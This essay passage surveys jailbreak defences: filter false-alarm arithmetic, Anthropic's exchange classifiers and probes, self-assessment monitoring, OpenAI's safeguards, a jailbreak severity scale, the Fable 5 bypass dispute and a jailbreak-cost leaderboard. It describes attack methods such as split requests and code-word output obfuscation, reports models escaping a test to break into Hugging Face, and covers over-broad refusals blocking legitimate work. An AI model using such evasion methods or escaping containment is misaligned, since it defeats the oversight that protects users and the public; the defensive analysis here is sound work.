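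A defender can also generate new attacks instead of waiting for them. Nasr and colleagues point out that training image-recognition systems against a fixed set of attacks didn't make them robust, but generating new attacks throughout training did, though only against the kinds of attack generated. *DARWIN* (2026) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks by continuously training a filter against an automated attacker that also keeps changing. The filter caught 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine benchmarks. Training this way should reduce the delay before a filter learns a new technique, provided the automated attacker finds the technique before real attackers do.

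### A hundred thousand false alarms

The shop could stop every discount by blocking every message. Any less strict filter has to let some suspicious messages through, and attackers can exploit this. The problem is especially severe when harmful conversations are rare.

Suppose a large service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If staff spent five minutes checking each alarm, the service would need more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days.

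The table shows how low the false-positive rate would have to be for the alarms to mean much on their own.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | about 100 | about half |

Making the filter stricter does little to help. If a lower threshold raised detection from 95% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, the service would catch four more harmful conversations but wrongly flag another 100,000 harmless ones. At the original threshold, the filter would work well if a tenth of all conversations were harmful, because it would raise 950,000 true alarms and only 90,000 false ones.

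Nasr and colleagues found that filters can also make an assistant much less useful. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks. With either Protect AI or PIGuard, it completed only 39%. With Prompt Guard, it completed 72%, but adaptive attacks beat that filter 94% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office instructions, so a filter that blocked them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate work.

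Defences that don't depend on known attacks also have false positives. DoubtProbe, designed by Yin and colleagues, looks for signs that a request has been disguised. A language model turns the request into a structured outline, rebuilds the request from the outline alone, and compares the result with the original. If the user has scattered a harmful request across a complicated message, some of it should be missing from the rebuilt version. A separate check looks for harmful meaning in the original.

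DoubtProbe cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 29.3% to 10.0%, and of another set, which hid requests in code, from 15.2% to 0.1%. It wrongly blocked 2.2% of the requests in one harmless set and 1.6% in another. These are good results for a research test, but at a service that receives 10 million harmless requests a day, a 2% error rate would mean wrongly blocking about 200,000 of them.

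The service can reduce the number of false alarms by checking flagged conversations again with a slower, better filter. If the second filter also detects 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, about 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain. In practice, the two filters would make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

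Counting alarms by account can help too. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from two million customers, with five each. If false alarms were random, only about 20 innocent customers a day would trigger three or more, so someone who made dozens of blocked attempts would be easy to find. That is why UK AISI's advice to look for patterns across conversations is useful. But false alarms aren't random. A customer who works at a discount store might trigger the shop's word filter every time she mentions her job, so the shop should investigate before it bans her. An attacker could also spread attempts over many accounts, though that takes more work.

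### Late, but costly to beat

Defenders should plan as though their filters can always be broken, but nobody has proved this of deployed systems as a whole. The theorems make assumptions that real systems may not meet, and Nasr and colleagues tested only twelve defences. Even if the claim is true, defenders can't infer from it whether an attacker will need five minutes or five months.

Defences built from known attacks do not always fall behind. Peng's retrained filter stopped most of the variants it had never been given, and UK AISI notes that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with only one fully successful attack. A filter falls behind when a technique differs enough from the attacks it learned from. It can also fail against techniques the defender has long known about, since Nasr's attackers succeeded mostly with familiar ideas.

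The evidence best fits the view that defences arrive late but take a lot of effort to beat, though only for the stronger defences. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) provides one of the few direct measurements of that effort. JBShield looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal states, and attacks on it had a reported success rate of 0% in some tests. Derya and Sunar's adaptive attack beat its detector 46.2% of the time on average, and up to 53.4%. They then built a new defence that compares signals from several layers of the model. Their best attack on the new defence succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing, even with full knowledge of how the defence worked. They designed both the defence and the attacks on it, so someone else may find a better attack.

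Attacks can also become easier once someone has found a method. UK AISI's attack took months to develop, but running it cost only a few hundred dollars for each system. A researcher at a leading company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. If somebody released a tool that did the same thing, much of the protection this difficulty provides would disappear until defenders responded.

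Making attacks harder is still worthwhile, because many attackers are casual users, like most of the people Shen and colleagues found sharing jailbreaks in 2023. A filter that blocks copied prompts and simple rewordings will stop many of them, and few people would spend weeks on an attack for a gain as small as £12 off a kettle.

Whether a late response is good enough depends on how much harm an attacker can do before the repair. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid response works best when developers can find new jailbreaks and update their systems quickly, and when each failure does only limited harm. The kettle shop can meet these conditions by checking its sales every evening. A company whose model could give substantial help with a weapon can't rely on repairs alone, because a single successful conversation might give an attacker enough help.

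## Defences that judge the whole exchange

A company that can't tolerate a single successful attack needs a safeguard that works on techniques nobody has seen yet. One way to build it is to check what the exchange is producing rather than whether a message looks like an attack. The kettle shop's customers can haggle in limericks, in cipher or in five polite steps, but every successful attempt ends with the chatbot offering a kettle for less than the proper price. A filter that detects such offers can catch the attack whichever technique the customer used.

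Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, are the best-documented defence of this kind. They are meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described a second version in January 2026.

### Written rules and two filters

The classifiers are named after a "constitution", the written rules used to generate their synthetic training examples. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most strictly controlled group under the treaty on chemical weapons. The shop could write down that sale dates are public and staff prices are secret, then generate hundreds of conversations about each without waiting for a customer to attack.

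In the first version, one classifier read the user's message and another read the reply as the model wrote it. The system resisted jailbreaks well in Anthropic's tests and public challenge, but it added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, a large increase given that the checks nearly always find nothing.

### Split requests and coded answers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Both came from reading the question and the answer separately.

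In a reconstruction attack, the user breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a longer text and has the model put them together. For example, a customer might hide the words of a discount request among the lines of a long stock list, so that the input filter receives what looks like a stock list.

In output obfuscation, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that only someone who has read the question can understand it. Suppose the customer tells the chatbot that "gift wrapping" will stand for thirty per cent off. If the chatbot then replies that the kettle comes with gift wrapping, an output filter that checks only this reply cannot detect the discount.

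These attacks also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of very hard science questions correctly without a disguise, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured by this, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less. Zhu and colleagues later measured much smaller losses in accuracy on stronger models.

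### How the second version works

The main change was to replace the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It checks the user's message first, then checks the reply in small batches as the model writes, and can stop the reply partway through. When the chatbot offers gift wrapping, the classifier has already read the earlier messages that show what the customer meant by it. Split requests also become easier to catch, because the model often reassembles the pieces in its reply, where they resemble the ciphers the classifier has learned to block.

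Anthropic made its first exchange classifier by giving the existing type of input classifier the reply as well as the input, with no special training. The improvement therefore didn't depend on collecting examples of the new attacks. But the old output filter was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so some of the gain may have come from using a more capable model to check the replies.

Reading everything with the larger model raised the cost of the safeguards by half. Anthropic reduced this by checking each exchange with a cheaper classifier first and sending only the suspicious ones to the better one. If the cheap check costs a penny per exchange, the better one costs three pence, and ten of 100 exchanges need both, the total is 100 + 30 = 130 pence instead of 300. The cheap check can be set to flag borderline exchanges because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than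 a refusal.

The final system replaces the cheap classifier with something cheaper still. A language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token it reads or writes. A linear probe multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w* learned in training, and adds up the results with a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

A higher score means that the model's internal activity more closely resembles its activity during harmful exchanges. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

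Training the probe was harder than running it, because each training label applied to a whole exchange but the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two of the chatbot's replies begin "The kettle you asked about costs", one ends with £40 and the other with £28, and only one of them is forbidden. The shared opening is harmless, but ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm before the chatbot had named a price.

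Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by weighting the error at each token in proportion to *e*^score. If the opening scores −3 and the price scores 2, the weights are about 0.05 and 7.4, so the price accounts for more than 99% of what the probe learns from that reply. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word couldn't trigger an alarm.

Used alone, the probe missed surprisingly few attacks, roughly 1.4% on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers. This was only slightly more than a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 missed, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the reply. They acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success, since some useful material could have come out before the alarm.

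The probe and the separate classifier also made different mistakes. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, so the pair is more valuable than expected from either one's miss rate alone.

In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the exchange classifier. The decision then rests on a combined score:

combined score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

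Suppose the shop blocks any reply with a combined score above 0. A customer asks an innocent question about staff prices, and the probe gives the exchange a score of 2 while the classifier gives it −3. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35, or −0.25, so the reply goes through.

### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic paid people to attack each design, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The attackers had to get answers to eight forbidden questions using one technique. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

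| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Computing cost (two filters = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

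The final system is much cheaper than the old design, adding only about 1% to the cost of running the model. The evidence on security is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce three or four vulnerabilities, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs together provide stronger evidence, with eight vulnerabilities in nearly a million attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Even this comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

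Nobody in the final test, which took an estimated 1,736 hours, found a technique that got detailed answers to all eight questions. That is a good result against human bounty hunters, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort. UK AISI's automated attack on classifiers protecting Anthropic's models, published a month after the second version, is another reason for caution.

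Most of the fall in refusals happened before the new design arrived. Anthropic reports a fall of 87%, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05%, but a later build of the original two-filter design already refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one.

The 0.05% also applies only to this set of classifiers. In August 2026 the technology writer Mike Loukides described a daily digest of news articles from sites such as Hacker News, made with the help of Anthropic's Sonnet 5. It stopped working after a couple of months. According to the error message, the cause was "intentionally broad" safeguards against cyberattacks.

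A classifier also has to be running wherever people can use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues had found the same kind of problem on a smaller scale during testing, when bugs in the surrounding software worked as jailbreaks.

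### Is this still pattern matching?

An exchange classifier still matches patterns, though at a higher level. It judges new text by its resemblance to its training examples, and some of what it learns from them is about attacks, such as what a cipher looks like. It can therefore fail on an exchange unlike any it was trained on.

A defence that judges the whole exchange has to detect the forbidden content, which varies much less than the disguises used to request it. That content usually has to appear somewhere in the exchange, because the attacker needs an answer they can use.

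Part of OpenAI's system relies even less on recognising attacks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first check on conversations has been a fast classifier that looks only for a sensitive topic, such as biology. If it finds one, a second classifier that uses more compute judges the content. The first check therefore doesn't have to detect a jailbreak. A student who asks about cell division may set it off, but this only leads to the second check and doesn't affect the student.

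A classifier that judges the whole exchange can still miss harm that depends on other exchanges. If the customer and the chatbot agreed on the code in an earlier chat that the classifier can't read, the offer of gift wrapping looks innocent again. Someone can also split a task between two accounts so that neither exchange is forbidden on its own.

A classifier also has to understand what it reads. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared specialised filters on the market with general-purpose language models. The filters recognised some familiar jailbreaks, but their detection rates sometimes fell close to zero on harmful questions that were plainly worded or encoded in Base64. Asking a general-purpose model whether the question was harmful worked much better. The models tested are old now, but newer ones should understand more, which is an argument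 for using the most capable model available as the judge.

### When the model reviews its own conversation

Sending every conversation to a second large model would be expensive. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

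If the shop's chatbot did this after the gift-wrapping conversation, it might report a probable unauthorised discount, mark it as low priority, and explain that the customer had set up a code for thirty per cent off.

The method needs little extra computing because the model has just processed the conversation and the system still holds its calculations in memory. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* that the output is about ten tokens and the extra computing is less than 2%. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

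On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%. The stronger classifier was a language model following written instructions, so these figures measure agreement between two models and don't reflect misuse that neither flagged.

Self-assessment should improve with each new model, because the model that had the conversation also judges it and can read whatever it could read when it answered. 凤凰网 reports that the smallest of four models tested caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same false-positive rate. The method also extended to kinds of harm absent from the training data. When the researchers removed all examples of fraud from that data, the model still caught more than 80% of fraud.

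Claude learned to make these assessments from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which applied the full safety rules to example conversations. Further training rewarded Claude for getting the format, category and priority right. However, Claude may inherit the stronger model's blind spots.

A more basic objection to self-assessment is that the model judging the exchange may be the one the attacker has just misled. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that small outside filters understand less, but a prompt that misled the main model has not necessarily misled them. Self-assessment works only if asking the model to review the exchange makes it stop accepting the attacker's framing.

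Many jailbroken models can tell that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. GPT-4o did something similar with emoji. In such cases, asking the model directly about safety gives it a second chance to act on what it has recognised.

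Gradual erosion is a harder case. Bullwinkel and colleagues found signs that Crescendo makes the model internally represent harmful answers as less harmful, and questioning the same model later may not undo that. Probes that read a misled model's activations are vulnerable to the same problem, so Anthropic has good reason to keep a separate classifier in its blocking system. A model that deceived people by its own choice could also lie in its assessment.

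Self-assessment worked poorly as a live block. In a test reported by 凤凰网, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see at once which message had failed and reword it until one got through. Anthropic therefore runs it silently. An attacker whose request succeeds doesn't learn whether Claude has flagged it, so there is much less to adapt to, but the attacker has already received the answer.

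### Review across accounts and over time

A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking at a busy service, but it is more acceptable when the flags only decide what people review first. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's system groups the flags by organisation every night and reports any organisation with several high-priority flags in a day to the company's safety staff.

Through this grouping, Anthropic has uncovered misuse on a scale that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which it reported to the US centre for missing and exploited children. In September, it found a group using Claude's coding tool to automate romance and investment scams.

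This kind of review can also catch a task split between several chats, which no exchange classifier can do. If one customer asks the shop's chatbot for a price on Monday and the profit margin on Thursday, someone who reads both chats can see what the customer is trying to find out. Two customers with separate accounts are harder to connect, unless they share a payment card or ask in suspiciously similar words.

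Anthropic listed real-time classifiers and offline monitoring separately in a May 2025 safeguards report, and its *Usage Policy* (2026) does the same. Real-time safeguards may block an output, while suspected violations found through monitoring can lead to a warning, slower service or loss of the account.

The reviewers' findings can also prevent later attacks. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that flagged outputs can lead to changes in a model's training or in the standing instructions of models already in use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including systems for tracking dissidents and a network of fake dating apps. The report is good evidence that monitoring catches serious groups, but it can't show how many went unnoticed.

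Reviewing weeks of conversations requires someone to store them, and some businesses pay for Claude on condition that Anthropic doesn't. In November 2026, Anthropic began a public test of a system for these customers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

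### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a broader set of safeguards: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it from other systems, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what gets through. The company had strengthened these safeguards after July, when its own models escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Much of the document therefore concerns models that misbehave without any user encouraging them, but the same safeguards apply to jailbreaks.

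The balance between them changes as a model approaches release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it can't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Once the public can use the model, isolation is less practical, so the company depends more on the model's training, classifiers and later investigation.

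After a model is released, AI agents and human staff search for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or copying the model, and can combine evidence from several accounts. OpenAI also limits some of its models' strongest cybersecurity and biology abilities to specialists it has vetted. An anonymous attacker may still jailbreak a model, but will gain access to fewer of these abilities.

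The two companies' safeguards act at very different times:

| Safeguard | What it judges | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | Who is asking | Before the conversation |
| Safety training | The request, as the model understands it | While the model answers |
| Probes and exchange classifiers | The conversation and the reply so far | While the model answers, and can cut it off |
| Limits on tools and network access | Nothing, since they restrict every action alike | Whenever the model tries to act |
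| Self-assessment | The finished exchange | Afterwards, by flagging it for review |
| Account review | Many conversations, sometimes from many accounts | Hours or days later, by restricting accounts |

Only the first four can prevent harm during the conversation in which it arises. Self-assessment and account review can stop later conversations, which helps a lot against a scam that needs thousands of messages but does little when someone needed only one answer.

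The delay depends partly on what happens after an alarm. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited access to the internet. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours before the company stopped it. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), any such alarm paused the work automatically, and staff could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

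## How serious a jailbreak is, and how current models hold up

How quickly a company needs to act on a jailbreak depends on how much harm it makes possible, and the bare news that someone has jailbroken a model doesn't settle that. Suppose the owner of the kettle shop hears that people are jailbreaking the chatbot. Before switching it off for the night, the owner would want answers to four questions:

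- What are people getting? A free tea towel costs the shop less than a leaked list of what it pays its suppliers.
- How broadly does the trick work? It might apply to one kettle or to everything in the shop.
- How easily does it work? Some tricks take an hour of patient rewording, and others take one pasted message.
- Could people get the same thing without it? If the local newspaper has printed a voucher for thirty per cent off, a customer who tricks the chatbot into giving thirty per cent off has gained nothing.

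A trick that works first time on every product would be alarming in most weeks and harmless in the week of the voucher.

### A draft scale

Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), to turn such answers into a rating. It covers only cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes, and the total determines its level.

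| Axis | What the assessor judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Scanners, public tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
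| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the technique into a running attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

A score of zero on the capability gain axis ends the assessment and makes the jailbreak CJS-0. The quality of the output affects this score. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws in a program and only an expert can tell which two are real, the attacker still needs an expert. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak could give an experienced hacker a great deal of help and still take weeks of careful prompting to use.

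The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer can't quickly fix the weakness, or if the jailbreak becomes much more serious when combined with other known jailbreaks.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored as severe, because it would have given attackers something they could not get elsewhere. A jailbreak that gets the same output from a model today rates CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

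The available tools used as the baseline for measuring a jailbreak include other AI models with weak safeguards. In May 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a capable Chinese model. Its *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks. A public jailbreak written for the previous version still worked unchanged.

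If DeepSeek's model can already help with a certain cyberattack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Claude adds little capability and scores close to zero. That score is a fair estimate of the extra harm, since the attacker could have used DeepSeek instead. But it also means that jailbreaks of every other model are scored against the help already available from the least protected capable model.

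### The Fable 5 case

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at first only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to find and repair security flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers the underlying model better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only the safeguards kept ordinary users from using that ability.

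Researchers at Amazon found a way past them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

The US government learned of the report and, on Friday 12 June, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable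 way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and by 30 June it had lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

Anthropic argued from the start that the bypass was minor because the flaws in the demonstration were simple and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In its later, more detailed tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. On the CJS scale, such a jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and therefore rate CJS-0.

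Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied, that one narrow bypass justifies a recall. The company suspects that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so this standard would halt nearly all new releases. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

The government's reasons are harder to assess. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote when the controls ended that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His wording suggests he thought Fable 5 needed official approval before it could return.

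There was a reasonable case for caution on 12 June, because Fable 5 was three days old and a serious bypass could have given the public the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but it doesn't rule out that the same technique could have found harder ones in other programs. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor.

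However, the evidence favours Anthropic on what Amazon demonstrated. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit code, Fable 5 gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's claim that the bypass reached only routine defensive work is less convincing. Its own list of uses puts exploit development in the "high-risk dual use" category, which Fable 5's classifiers should block. Finding flaws that other models can already find belongs to a lower-risk category. The exploit code therefore seems to fall in a category that Anthropic meant to block, even though it gave attackers no new ability. What a jailbreak unblocks and what was already available elsewhere are separate questions, because a jailbreak can be real and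 still do no measurable damage.

### Why the repair caused more false alarms

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase.

Blocking some legitimate requests was hard to avoid. Programmers constantly ask AI models to read code and fix its flaws, and the request looks the same whether the flaw is trivial or one that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic wants to allow help with trivial flaws and block help with those only Fable 5 could find. To separate them precisely, a classifier would have to judge how difficult each flaw is for other models, and the correct answer would change whenever a competitor released a better model. Blocking more requests to find and fix flaws is simpler, but it stops more programmers from getting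 legitimate help.

The 99% figure applies to one reported technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would resist someone who adapted that technique to get round it. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to twelve published defences, most of the defences failed.

Anthropic's main protection against such near misses is the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block. Suppose the kettle shop can't afford to sell its £40 kettle for less than £30. If the filter blocks only offers below £30, the shop loses money on anyone who gets slightly past it. If the filter blocks every offer below £36, a customer who gets slightly past it may pay £34, which the shop can afford. But the filter will also block a £35 offer from a customer who is entitled to £5 off for a dented box.

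How wide the margin should be depends on how much an attacker would gain by getting past it. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities in biology that they could not find anywhere else, a much larger potential gain than in the Amazon case. Harmless and harmful biology work are also difficult to tell apart. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, which a filter might well flag as suspicious. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which it considered better than delaying the whole model for weeks or months.

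On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its testing, Fable 5 then sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could ask about their symptoms or laboratory results with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

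The 85% is also a rough measure of how wide the original margin was. If the requests the new filter now allows are acceptable, the old one was wrong to block about 85 of every 100 requests it blocked. The remaining blocks still affect many legitimate users, because requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design go to Claude Opus 5 instead of Fable 5. A false positive therefore gets the user a less capable answer rather than no answer. That makes a wide margin easier to tolerate, but a drug researcher who needs the better model still can't use it for these requests.

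Anthropic checked that harmful and dual-use requests still generally trigger the narrower filter, but a thinner margin leaves less room for error when someone gets slightly past the filter.

### Pliny's screenshots

The hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and Anthropic denied it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described using several AI agents to prompt the model. Pliny published screenshots and what they said was the model's system prompt.

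Anthropic rejected the claim, saying that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its view, Pliny had merely got the model to continue after it had refused, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. It added that the classifiers guarding against the worst risks run separately and would still have worked. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to obtain dangerous material.

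These accounts may be compatible. Pliny could have overcome the model's safety training without overcoming the classifiers. *SoK* only requires the reply to fulfil a request that the model would normally refuse, so this could count as a jailbreak under its definition even if the same information is in any library. Anthropic also requires meaningful help with a high-risk activity, so it doesn't count this as a jailbreak. The accounts differ partly on what happened and partly on whether a jailbreak must provide such help.

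People outside Anthropic can't easily check either account. Pliny chose which screenshots to publish, and a screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote the text, particularly since Fable 5 passes some requests to another model. Anthropic was judging its own product. The alleged system prompt is little evidence for either account, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk.

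### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

Independent tests avoid some of these problems by applying the same method to several companies' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. The researchers, most of them from FAR.AI, ran the final tests in July.

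The researchers collected 67 known techniques, mostly from publications, code repositories and online forums, and built software to combine them. There were more than 100 million possible combinations. The software picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They tried each of these 1,500 combinations on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

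To save money, they tested in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half of those in an area, they tried it on 24 new ones there, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in one or more areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
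|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

On the two weaker models, the expert's combinations were universal far more often than random ones (77% compared with 6.3% on Grok 4.5, and 46% compared with 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro). The expert relied on a small set of effective techniques, while the random combinations included many techniques that had no effect or weakened the attack. The expert's attacks did well in the same areas as the random ones, so the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively.

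The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because nobody found a universal jailbreak whose cost could be measured. A thousand failures don't prove that none exists. If one in every 333 combinations were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time, and there would be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among the 100 million combinations. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number less likely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

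Timm and colleagues assume an attacker who already has their software, so the dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an even lower price of $24 for Grok 4.5 on cyberattacks alone. In a sample, the automatic judges also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people recognised, so the true counts may be higher.

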